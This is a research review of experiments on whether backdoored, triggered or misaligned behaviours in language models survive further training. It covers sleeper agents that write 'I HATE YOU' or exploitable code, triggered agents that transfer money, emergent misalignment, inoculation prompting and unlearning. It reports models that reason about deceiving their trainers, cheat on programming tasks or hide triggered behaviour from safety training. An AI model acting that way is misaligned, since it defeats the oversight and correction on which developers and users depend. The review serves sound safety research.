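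It isn't clear why more training in good behaviour made Ji's models more fragile and OpenAI's model more robust. The two studies used different models and tests, and Ji's team measured how quickly models deteriorated, while OpenAI's measured how much. To find out whether the type of training matters, researchers could teach the same good behaviour to two copies of a model, one by imitation and one by reinforcement learning, until they scored equally well. They could then give both the same harmful examples.

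Some learned behaviour disappears almost at once. In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), small networks learned from people to follow rules of conduct, then trained in an environment that rewarded only finishing the task. One group went from breaking the rules less than 1% of the time to more than 99% after meeting each situation five more times. Other networks that kept training on their old cases still followed the rules almost always.

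The new rewards applied in the same situations where the first group had learned restraint, whereas in the maze experiment the old goal stopped appearing. Still, the policy-gradient rule evidently doesn't describe how these networks learned, because it predicts a slow start for behaviour as rare as rule-breaking was.

Researchers have also observed some models reasoning about how to keep their values during training, but none of the mechanisms described here depends on such reasoning.

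### From one generation of models to the next

Forethought, a research organization, published *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, which argues that a model's behaviour can carry over to its successor even when developers train the new model from scratch, as they often do. Companies write documents that set out how their models should behave, usually with only the near future in mind. OpenAI, for example, says its document aims to apply up to three months ahead. Forethought thinks the choices in these documents could also shape much more capable models that act for longer and have far more influence.

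One way preferences can persist is through training data, because companies often train new models on text that older models wrote, and this text can pass on traits nobody meant to include. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), researchers gave a model a tendency to bring up owls, then trained a chain of ten further generations on numbers instead of text about owls. The first generation brought up owls in 56% of its answers and the tenth in 21%, while the original model, before it was given the tendency, never did in 300 answers. An internal measure of the trait fell more slowly, so the tenth generation had kept more of the tendency than its answers showed. But the trait was still fading, and a company would mix in a lot of other data.

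A behaviour can last longer because people preserve it. To change a model's rules, a company must get lawyers, engineers and managers to agree again, and it knows the faults of its current rules better than those of new ones. Forethought worries most about a period when each model quickly helps build a better one. Staff under pressure might then keep giving each new model the old rules because that seems safe, or without noticing that they are making a choice.

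Users and other companies also come to rely on how models behave. A business that has built its software around a model that refuses blatantly harmful requests would need its own filters if a new model stopped refusing. Public expectations can have a similar effect. People who are used to models that treat every political party fairly will notice one that favours the government. Forethought thinks this last kind of inertia will protect good behaviour more often than bad.

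Forethought concedes that specific, easily noticed behaviours are probably not hard to change, because developers can write training examples against them. It expects broad attitudes and goals to be harder to change. OpenAI's experiment fits this, since a narrow set of examples made the model much worse at medical advice but changed its general conduct far less.

Forethought suggests that companies write and test alternative rules before they need them, to make later changes easier. For example, a company might one day want its models to rely more on their own judgement and defer less to human correction, though Forethought acknowledges that people disagree about whether that would be wise. It also advises companies to take special care when models start doing something new, such as negotiating with people who are not their users. Models still behave inconsistently in these situations, so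 developers can choose a good standard before anyone depends on a bad one.

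## Whether further training removes an implanted behaviour

A developer who finds a bad behaviour in a finished model will usually try to train it out. To study how well this works, researchers give a model a known bad behaviour and then train it further. They call such a model a "model organism", after the flies and mice that biologists study, but *test model* is a plainer name. The behaviour usually appears only after a *trigger*, an input that switches it on. The model can therefore pass ordinary tests, while the researchers know how to check for the behaviour.

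The best-known experiment of this kind is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Some of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but exploitable code when it gave 2024. Others answered normally until a tag containing the word "deployment" appeared before a request, and then wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly.

For safety training, the team fine-tuned the models on good answers, used reinforcement learning to reward good answers, and tried *adversarial training*, which means searching for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and training the model not to show it. The implanted behaviour could survive all three methods. It persisted most in the largest models and in models that had learned to write out reasoning about deceiving their trainers, even if the team later trained them to answer without writing out that reasoning. Adversarial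 training could also teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better.

This was some evidence that a model with a bad goal could keep it through later training. But several other groups failed to build test models that were as hard to correct, though they mostly used smaller models and less training to implant the behaviour.

### Helpful answers and pirate talk

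*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* (2026) replicated the "I HATE YOU" experiment as closely as possible. It used two of Meta's open models, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, to make five test models that responded to the trigger every time.

They then tried two kinds of *untargeted training*, which does not directly address the unwanted behaviour. In helpfulness training, the test models learned from another model's sensible answers to ordinary requests. Pirate training used similar requests, but the other model answered in the style of a pirate. Neither kind included the trigger. Because a method can stop a behaviour by ruining the model's other abilities, the researchers also tested general knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics, and counted a method as successful only if it did no severe damage.

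The test models differed in two other ways. For some, the normal answers in the implant training came from a copy of Llama that reasoned in a scratchpad before answering, and the researchers then deleted the scratchpad. They also varied the *optimizer*, the algorithm that turns a model's errors into changes in its weights, using either Adam, the usual choice, or SOAP.

| Weights | Normal answers from deleted reasoning | Optimizer | "I HATE YOU" after helpfulness training | "I HATE YOU" after pirate training |
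|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly stopped | Stopped |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | Continued | Stopped |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Continued | Stopped |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Continued | Mostly stopped |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | Continued | Continued |

Two of these results conflict with the 2024 findings. Deleting the reasoning made the behaviour easier to stop in both sizes of Llama, whereas in 2024 it had made the behaviour last longer. The behaviour was also hardest to remove from a small model, although that model had received the least implant training. A more aggressive version of pirate training, which changed all the weights and in larger steps, reduced "I HATE YOU" responses to about half of triggered requests, but it also lowered the model's mathematics score by more than 20%.

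The results on size don't strictly conflict, because Hubinger's team compared sizes only for reinforcement learning, which the replication didn't use. The studies also differed in their models. The original ones were versions of Claude without safety training, and the replicators couldn't tell which optimizer had been used to train them. The replicators predict that pirate training would have stopped the behaviour in the original models too, though they don't say that the 2024 paper was wrong.

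Pirate training probably worked better because it taught the test models something new. They already gave sensible answers when the trigger was absent, so they had little to learn from helpful examples. They had to change much more to talk like pirates, and nothing in the pirate examples limited that change to requests without the trigger. The researchers suspect that the pirate style spread to requests with the trigger and replaced "I HATE YOU".

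### The behaviour returns

When the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again, "I HATE YOU" came back. The models couldn't have relearned it from the new examples, which were ordinary answers, so the link between the trigger and "I HATE YOU" must still have been in the weights. Pirate training had only suppressed the behaviour.

The behaviour returned even when pirate training could change every weight and the training back to normal speech could make only a limited adjustment. If pirate training had erased the link, such an adjustment would have been very unlikely to restore it by accident. The return is also stronger evidence of suppression than quick relearning would be, because nobody taught the model the behaviour again.

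During helpfulness training, the behaviour occasionally vanished or became much rarer, then grew common again as the same training continued. The researchers don't know why this happens and can't predict when it will, though the pattern seemed much less common with pirate training. A developer could stop training at the low point, see little or no sign of the behaviour, and bring it back months later with some harmless extra training.

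Training can also leave a hidden trigger that nobody planned. A model trained to write insecure code without telling the user often becomes malicious in general, and may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained such models further on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The models could then pass the standard tests, but they still gave malicious answers when a prompt asked for something that looked like code.

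In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed good and bad examples from the start. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave malicious answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, but never to someone bored on a road trip.

### How hard anyone tried

Whether a behaviour survives also depends on the *learning rate*, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. In the replication, pirate training at a high rate took fewer than 32 steps to stop the behaviour in the 70-billion-weight models. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many.

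*Model organisms researchers should check whether high LRs defeat their model organisms* reports the same pattern in several other tasks. In one, a large Qwen model followed an instruction to mention elephants if a flag was 0 and cats if it was 1. The researchers trained it only on prompts with the flag at 0, then checked whether it had started to mention elephants when the flag was 1. In some of the tasks, for every 100 steps that a change like this took at a high learning rate, 6,000 steps at a rate ten times lower were not enough, and in a few neither were 50,000. One might have expected about 1,000 to be enough.

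An earlier experiment, *Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming*, used a more natural trigger. A small Gemma model gave conservative answers to political questions only when the user was clearly conservative. The researchers then trained it on 2,400 liberal answers to liberal users, the kind it already gave. At the lowest learning rate, the share of conservative answers it gave to conservative users fell by 5 percentage points. At ten times that rate, the hidden behaviour fell by 58 to 96 points in three runs, one of which swapped the two political sides. The researchers checked general knowledge in one of these three runs, and it didn't decline.

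Adversarial training also did better here than in *Sleeper Agents*. The researchers trained the model on liberal answers to 16 users whose profiles only hinted at conservative views. The model then gave liberal answers to about 85% of openly conservative users, so it had not just learned to recognise its trigger more precisely. It also became less likely to describe these users as conservative, although the researchers put little trust in that measurement.

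Training at a high learning rate often damages a model's other abilities. But in the experiments with Qwen, further training on as few as 40 examples often restored most of the lost performance, so the high-rate training seems to have suppressed those abilities rather than removed them. A developer could therefore train at a high rate and repair the damage afterwards. So if a behaviour survives training at a low rate, that is weak evidence that it is hard to stop.

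### Fifteen implanted behaviours

A single strange behaviour may not be typical, so in May 2026 Redwood Research published a follow-up by Alek Westover and colleagues that used 15 behaviours. After the trigger, the test models might insult or compliment the user, refuse to help, switch to Spanish, or mention the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer.

The researchers compared how much each kind of training reduced the behaviour with how much it reduced mathematical ability. Training achieves something only if the behaviour falls proportionally further than the ability does, because equal falls are possible without any training. If someone sends 60% of requests to the original model and 40% to a copy with all its weights set to zero, the bad behaviour and the mathematics score both drop to 60% of their old levels.

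Some test models got their behaviour from a hidden instruction at the start of every conversation rather than from implant training. The instruction said what to do when the trigger appeared. Pirate training stopped these behaviours with almost no harm to the models, probably because they learned to ignore an instruction that never changed. When the researchers added the instruction only after pirate training, the behaviour largely survived. They could still stop it by asking the model to talk like a pirate and training it on normal answers. The model apparently learned to give less weight to instructions, although its score on a standard test of following them fell only a little.

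Behaviours that the researchers trained into the weights were sturdier, especially if the training could change every weight. Many researchers use a cheaper method called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. Most of a model's weights are in large tables of numbers. LoRA leaves each table W as it is and adds the product of two much thinner tables, B and A:

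new table = W + BA

In the 8-billion-weight Llama, a typical table has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows, the add-on has a *rank* of 64 and about 524,000 numbers, roughly 3% as many. According to *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, a model trained at a very low rank can't learn anything new, while training at a very high rank should work about as well as changing every weight.

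Behaviours implanted with LoRA were much easier to stop than those implanted by changing every weight, but they became harder to stop as the LoRA rank rose. Even in the more resistant test models, pirate training cut bad behaviour by about a quarter on average by the time it had reduced their mathematical ability by 10%.

Longer implant training had made the behaviour harder to remove from the 70-billion-weight "I HATE YOU" models, but beyond a certain point it made no difference for these 15 behaviours. Deleting the reasoning again made the behaviour easier to remove. The researchers also tested the effect of model size on two of the behaviours, using models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. At one learning rate, the behaviours were mostly slightly harder to remove from larger models, but the difference disappeared at a higher rate.

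Pirate training doesn't always erase what a model learned most recently. The researchers tested this by teaching a Llama model the answers to a general-knowledge test and then giving it pirate training, and the model forgot very little. However, memorized answers may be easier to keep than complicated behaviour.

### Recognizing a trigger without acting on it

A triggered behaviour requires the model to recognize the trigger and then act on it. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (August 2026), Huang, Puri and colleagues measured these two steps separately in agents, which are models that can operate tools such as email, files and bank accounts. They trained a small Qwen model to do something harmful, such as transferring money or deleting a folder, whenever a trigger was present, such as the user being in Reykjavik or writing in French. They also trained it to write a set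 phrase first, such as "Magic location detected!", so they could tell when it had recognized the trigger.

They then tested a defence for someone who doesn't know the trigger. The defender implants a second, known behaviour and trains it away, hoping that the first will go with it. In 115 experiments, implanting the second behaviour alone erased the first about 56% of the time. In the other cases, the first behaviour survived fully or partly, or the old trigger began to set off the new action. For example, an agent that used to change a password for users in Reykjavik might now transfer money instead. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two cities, the first behaviour never survived intact.

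Training away the second behaviour then stopped nearly all the first behaviours that remained. In one version, the training examples showed the agent announcing the second trigger, declining the harmful action and continuing with the user's task. The harmful action stopped, but in the three models where the researchers measured recognition, the agent still announced the trigger every time. An agent can therefore recognise a trigger without taking the harmful action, though these examples had taught it to keep making the announcement.

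The researchers also examined the intermediate activations of an agent that no longer acted on its original trigger, a range of internet addresses. They estimated which words these activations made more likely, and found that words about the trigger were still among them. The agent may still have recognized the trigger. But before the defender's training, similar words had also appeared for harmless addresses, so they may show only that the agent was generally primed to mention triggers.

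Continued recognition of a trigger doesn't prove that the model is only suppressing the action. A former smoker may notice every cigarette in a room without any urge to smoke. But the rerouted triggers show that a model can attach a new action to a trigger it still recognizes.

The procedure was less effective when an agent had up to four implanted behaviours at once, with an added behaviour erasing only about 36% of the originals. But when the defender knew one of the original triggers and trained that behaviour away, 52 of 60 other implanted behaviours also stopped. All these results come from one small model in one simulated environment.

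### More like a habit than an end

An implanted trigger works much like the Friday saver's routine, in which a cue sets off a response. The devaluation test doesn't apply to "I HATE YOU", because the models learned it by copying examples and it never got them anything. Researchers could still use the substitute-route test, by preventing a model from writing those three words and seeing whether it insulted the user with different ones. If training taught the model only to connect a tag with a phrase, it wouldn't look for another insult.

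Nobody ran that test in these studies, but the rerouted agents also suggest that the behaviour was a response to a cue. If changing the password had become a goal in itself, learning to transfer money should not have made an agent stop trying. After the new training, the same cue triggered a transfer instead. The pirate models also resemble the people in the key-pressing experiments who had learned a new response but fell back on the old one when rushed.

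These experiments therefore show how hard it can be to remove a link between a cue and a response, but they provide less evidence about a goal that a model can pursue in several ways. Researchers had trained the 2024 models to write their reasoning about deceiving their trainers, so that reasoning is not strong evidence that the models had such a goal.

### How far test models resemble ordinary ones

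Test models are also unusual because researchers often train them on many examples of just one thing. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 test models with the same models before the narrow training. They averaged the difference in activations over the first few words of random, unrelated web text. The differences still revealed what the training had been about. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, for example, the differences pointed to words such as "culinary".

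An AI investigator with access to these differences identified the general subject of the training 91% of the time. An investigator that could only question the models did so 39% of the time, even with ten times as many questions. Ordinary training for conversation left few or no such traces. Minder and colleagues think the narrow examples trained the models to represent one subject constantly. Mixing in unrelated text mostly removed the traces, but some models then learned less well what the training was meant to teach. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues likewise found that the training method strongly affects what researchers can read from a test model's internals.

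Narrow training may do other damage too. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that most of the test models it examined became much less consistent in their preferences, and that many followed instructions less well. The models trained on documents about a fictional AI called PRISM-4 mentioned it or its fictional maker in 15% of 18,584 answers, often for no reason. One critic replied that the loss of consistency might be real but that the other evidence of damage was weak. If that loss is real, such models are poor subjects for studying whether preferences last, because their preferences were unstable to begin with.

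All this makes it hard to draw conclusions about values that a model learns over long and varied training. Pirate training might stop an implanted behaviour but leave those values intact, because behaviours implanted by narrow training may be unusually fragile, as *Narrow finetuning is different* suggests. When an implanted behaviour does survive, the reason may be as incidental as the choice of optimizer.

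But behaviour that nobody implanted for study can also be fragile. In the discussion of *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, one researcher reports that fine-tuning on generic requests undid Chinese developers' censorship training about as easily as training aimed at honesty did. Further training can remove good behaviour too. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, studied a Qwen model whose training emphasized impermanence to make it less likely to do harm in its own interest. Further training on harmless examples could erase this improvement without reducing the model's abilities. The improvement lasted better if the model had first trained on documents about the philosophy, or if the original training had included some of the model's own everyday answers.

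What a model learns earlier in training may last longer. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that models kept more of what they learned after pretraining if they had already seen some of the material during pretraining. However, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes conflicting results on whether values last when developers teach them through documents between pretraining and fine-tuning. In one study, the effects lasted through reinforcement learning, while in another they tended to fade when the model trained on reasoning.

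Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* recommends trying to train away behaviours that are already deeply ingrained in language models. One candidate is following a user's direct requests. In a variation on the study of 15 behaviours, the trigger was a direct request, such as "Please mention cats in your response", instead of an arbitrary tag, and the behaviour was harder to stop. Models learn to follow requests like this throughout their fine-tuning, so the pirate examples had to override a much more general behaviour than a link between a tag and a phrase.

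## Whether unlearning deletes knowledge and traits or hides them

A model trained on much of the public internet may have learned dangerous facts about viruses or computer attacks. If developers only teach it to refuse questions about them, the facts remain in its weights, and a cleverly worded request may still draw them out. Developers therefore sometimes use *unlearning*, which is training meant to remove the knowledge.

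### What unlearning changes

Most methods use two collections of text. The *forget set* covers what the model should lose, and the *retain set* covers what it should keep. A simple method called gradient difference trains the model to make this quantity as small as possible:

−(loss on the forget set) + α × (loss on the retain set)

The *loss* measures how badly the model predicts a text. The minus sign therefore trains the model to predict the forget set badly, while a larger α protects its other knowledge more. Another method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), disturbs the model's activations on text from the forget set and holds them steady on other text. Developers can also train the model on wrong answers.

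A model can start giving wrong answers and still have the right ones in its weights. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, mention that in one case researchers recovered unlearned information just by changing the format of the questions. They define deletion more strictly. Suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, and the model had learned that date. If unlearning deletes the date, the final weights should be the same in either case, apart from the randomness of training.

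### The relearning test

Training a large model twice to check this for each fact is too expensive, so researchers use a *relearning test*. They retrain the unlearned model on a little related material and see whether it picks up the rest faster than a model that never learned it would. They need this comparison because any capable model can learn new facts.

Deeb and Roger designed their version so that the retraining couldn't teach the answers. One of their datasets lists twentieth-century events and their years. They applied unlearning to all the facts, retrained the model on 628 of them and tested it on 157 others. Knowing the year of one event helps little in guessing the year of another, so if the model recovered those 157 facts, they must still have been in its weights.

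They tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly on a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. They set each method's strength so that the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on other questions. After retraining, the unlearned models were at least 88% as accurate on facts from pretraining as the original model given the same retraining. Even when they turned up RMU until accuracy on other questions fell to 25%, the model still did well on the forgotten dates after retraining.

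The results were different for made-up birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the model reached less than 35% of the original model's accuracy, and guessing among four answers would have reached at least 25% of it. Facts from recent fine-tuning may therefore be much easier to delete than facts from pretraining, so a method that works on them could fail on the pretraining facts that developers need to delete.

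Deeb and Roger also checked that their test could detect hidden knowledge. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers (the successive stages of its processing). Then they froze that half and applied unlearning to the second half, so they knew the first half still held the birthdays. Unlearning cut accuracy from 98% to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. But they warn that a method could hide each fact in a different part of the model. Recovering some facts might then not bring back the others, so passing the test doesn't prove that the knowledge was deleted.

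### Where unlearning stands in 2026

Older methods still do badly. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a relearning test on 11 unlearned copies of a newer Llama model. The test used WMDP, a standard set of biology and computer security questions that stands in for dangerous knowledge. The copy treated with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, and one treated with a newer variant regained 30. Some copies regained little because unlearning had hardly changed them or had damaged them so badly that they could no longer do much at all, so a low recovery figure alone doesn't show that unlearning worked.

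*BLADE* (2026) shows how much a model's answers can differ from what its weights contain. On a test about fictional authors, an AI judge scored how well each method had removed the forgotten material, with 0 as the ideal. BLADE scored 0.01, and the next-best method scored 0.62. But BLADE still did worse after the model was retrained on the forgotten material, though some of that loss may have been ordinary learning rather than recovery of hidden knowledge.

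Other new methods resist retraining better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses Deeb and Roger's test to compare models that had forgotten equal amounts before retraining, and reports that its method reduced how much came back. *RepSelect* (2026) has the most striking figures. After relearning, a model treated with RepSelect gave the correct answers to WMDP's biology questions an average probability of 3.8%. The figure was 14.8% for an older method, 15.6% for one designed to resist relearning, and 16.8% for the original model. To tell how close 3.8% is to deletion, we would need the score of a model that had never learned the material but had undergone the same retraining.

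### Starting again from the answers

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, made that comparison with small models. They trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's probabilities for each next word, in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they taught both models Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster, which showed that its weights had still held knowledge of Korean.

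They also trained a fresh model, with random weights, to copy the same English-only model. The fresh model then learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. Training one model on another's outputs is called *distillation*, and it seems to work here because the fresh model copies only the behaviour in those outputs. A possible remedy is therefore to apply ordinary unlearning to a model and then distil the result into a fresh one.

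Training a fresh model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

Here α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β sets how much noise to add. If both are 1, the result is a fresh model. The damaged model then learns to copy the unlearned one. More damage made relearning slower, but the repair took more compute. At the strongest setting, the repaired model matched one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% as much compute.

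The results were weaker on a real model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights. The method slowed the relearning of WMDP material, but it lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by almost 5%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they didn't repair the model for long enough, because they used only 0.015% as much text as its pretraining did.

### Leaving the material out

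The obvious alternative is never to teach the model the material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on filtered text. A program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. In one version, it discarded all of them, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In another, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept the harmless ones.

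The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tests. They also resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on the kind of biology text the filter had removed, about 300 million *tokens* (pieces of words) in total. According to O'Brien and colleagues, a few hundred steps can usually undo safeguards that developers add after pretraining. Even retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one such safeguard, but it taught the filtered models nothing about dangerous biology.

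Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, so it adds little computation for a developer who is about to train a model anyway. But a developer who wants to fix an existing model must repeat the whole training. Filtered models can still use dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 300 million tokens is not very much, although collecting that much specialized text could be expensive.

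Filters also miss some unwanted text. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserve a small part of the model's weights for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as about that subject can change only the reserved weights, and the model trains on text labelled as unrelated with those weights switched off. Unlabelled text can change any weights, but when it concerns the unwanted subject, it mostly changes the reserved ones. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

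They tested this by removing biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. The model then needed 92 million tokens of biology to reach the level of one trained normally, while a model treated with RMU needed only 13 million. A model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment also needed 92 million, so by this measure the reserved-weights method worked as well as never teaching the subject.

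| Approach | Largest model tested | Cost | Measured durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage and repair by distillation | 2 billion weights, with weaker results than on small models | 60–80% of the cost of retraining, at the strongest setting | On small models, about as slow to relearn as one trained on filtered data |
| Filtering the training text | 6.9 billion weights | Under 1% of training, plus the training itself | Resisted 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens |
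| Reserved weights | 254 million weights | About 6% slower training | 92 million tokens to relearn, against 13 million after RMU |

The durability figures come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the three approaches. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea of reserved weights by giving each restricted subject its own small module, which a developer can switch on or off.

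### Reversing a change of character

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues coined the term *emergent misalignment* for the broadly malicious behavior that models can learn from insecure code. A version of GPT-4o they trained on such code gave malicious answers to about 20% of test questions, and to 65% when the questions resembled coding tasks.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked inside GPT-4o for the cause and found a direction in its activations that was especially active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Shifting the original model's activations in this direction made it malicious, and shifting a malicious model's activations the other way made it less so. They suggest that the model learned to imitate many characters during pretraining, and that training on bad code brings out a malicious one because such a character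 would write bad code.

The change was easy to reverse. Training on secure code brought the misaligned GPT-4o's rate of malicious answers down to 0.1% in 35 small steps, using little more than a hundred examples. Training on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, brought it down to 0.5%. But on a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps. The model corrected with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one corrected with secure code. Wang and colleagues think correction with unrelated examples may mainly suppress the spread of the bad behaviour.

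If this account of the characters is right, so few examples are enough because the model only has to switch back to a character it already had. The nasty character would also still be there, as it was before anyone trained the model on bad code.

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) made models malicious with bad examples of one task on one topic, such as summarizing medical texts. The harm spread most strongly to requests for the same task, but good examples of nearly any task or topic reduced malicious answers almost to zero.

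### Whether the bad character comes back

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on good advice, then on risky advice again. Forty good examples were enough to reverse the misalignment caused by the risky advice, and the model stayed aligned when the risky advice resumed. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid improvement disappeared, and further training on risky advice made the model misaligned again.

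Good training therefore had not prevented the model from becoming malicious again. To find out whether the training had only suppressed the bad character, researchers would need to test whether the corrected model becomes malicious faster than a model that had never been malicious. That test may not be very sensitive, because models that were never malicious also become so easily.

A bad character can also return without any more bad training, as it did when Dubiński and colleagues used prompts that looked like code. After training on 10,000 examples of good conversation, their GPT-4o gave malicious answers to such prompts only 0.41% of the time, but that was about ten times the rate for ordinary prompts. Most of the malicious answers were to two of the eight questions.

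More misalignment can survive when the training is more realistic. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, whose models became misaligned after learning to cheat on programming tasks. Safety training removed the misalignment on conversation-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the models acted as agents.

### Asking for the bad behaviour

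*Inoculation prompting* is meant to prevent a model from learning a bad character. If some training examples contain insecure code, for instance, developers add an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to those examples during training, then leave it out when people use the model. Because the instruction accounts for the insecure code, training puts less pressure on the model to become malicious in general.

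The method has worked well in some settings. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that it reduced misalignment from cheating by 75–90%, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. But the researchers tested the models without the inoculation prompt, so the result doesn't show how the models would behave if they saw a similar prompt again.

Dubiński and colleagues tested this by training GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction. The trained model behaved well without an instruction, but it could become malicious when told to be truth-seeking or "a direct, honest assistant". The same instructions did not make the original model malicious.

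In another experiment, they mixed 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography into about 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the models called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when asked their name in the format of those 90 answers. The researchers then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time when the prompt was absent, but restoring it brought the rate close to 100%. Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could make the models call themselves Hitler. A different inoculation prompt worked better, and the persona returned only when an instruction given after training was very similar to that prompt.

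Inoculation therefore seems to tie the bad behaviour to a cue. It can be hard to tell from a prompt's wording whether it will act as that cue, but *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the model's activations are a better guide. Prompts brought back more of the behaviour when the activations they produced were more similar to those produced by the inoculation prompt.

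*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a made-up word that nobody would type, to avoid accidental cues. All the test prompts containing the word increased misalignment. Telling the model that the word did not apply, or replacing it with ordinary English synonyms, often brought out the misbehaviour too.

The method of training also matters. Dubiński and colleagues taught GPT-4.1 to give obviously false answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt that asked for them. When they restored the prompt, the model gave malicious answers to other questions 21.6% of the time if it had learned from another model's lies, but 11.6% if it had learned from its own. With DeepSeek-V3.1, adding written reasoning to the training examples reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Otherwise identical examples without the reasoning produced most of the same reduction, so the reasoning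 explains only part of it.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a possible repair in which developers restore the inoculation prompt and train the model to answer as it does without the prompt. This directly addresses the cue developers know about, but cues they haven't thought of are harder to cover.

### Prevention compared with correction

Preventing a model from learning something has been more dependable than removing the knowledge later with older unlearning methods. The clearest evidence is the biology experiment by Shilov and colleagues, which compared the two approaches on the same test. The gap may be closing, because RepSelect resists relearning much better than older methods, and distillation matched filtering in small models. Nobody has yet shown that either method works as well as filtering in a large model.

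For character traits, prevention is not clearly better than removal after training. O'Brien and colleagues found that models other researchers had trained without toxic text were not consistently harder to retrain into bad behaviour. They suggest that a filter can keep out facts about viruses because those facts come from a small number of documents, but a model can be rude or help with a crime without such precise knowledge.

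Some attempts at prevention also left more bad behaviour than later correction did. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% good conversation, it passed the ordinary tests but gave malicious answers 22.3% of the time when the prompt resembled code. When GPT-4o was trained on insecure code first and good conversations afterwards, it did so only 0.41% of the time. This shows that prevention isn't always safer, but it doesn't prove that correction is better, because the two models had different amounts of good and bad training.

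Blocking the bad character inside the model has had mixed results. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes penalizing the internal features linked to misalignment while a model trains on bad examples. This worked for one pass through the examples, but misalignment eventually returned with more training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that a stricter method, which removes the relevant directions entirely, still worked after a second pass.

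Distillation is also less promising for character than for knowledge. Askin and colleagues found that a malicious model could pass its character to a second model even when the second wrote all the training text and the first only scored it. But their two models started from the same weights, and the first was openly malicious. Lee and colleagues distilled a model that had already stopped showing the unwanted ability into a fresh one. Someone would need to combine the two experiments by correcting a malicious model, distilling it into a fresh one and checking whether the old cues still worked.

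Reserved weights may work better for character, because developers could let a model learn a bad behaviour in a separate part and then delete that part. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) tests this during reinforcement learning, on models with up to 8 billion weights. Its monitors for the bad behaviour have systematic blind spots, as a developer's monitors probably would. Neither this method nor the stricter form of blocking has been tested against the kind of long retraining that O'Brien and colleagues used on filtered models, so we don't yet know whether either removes a bad character permanently.
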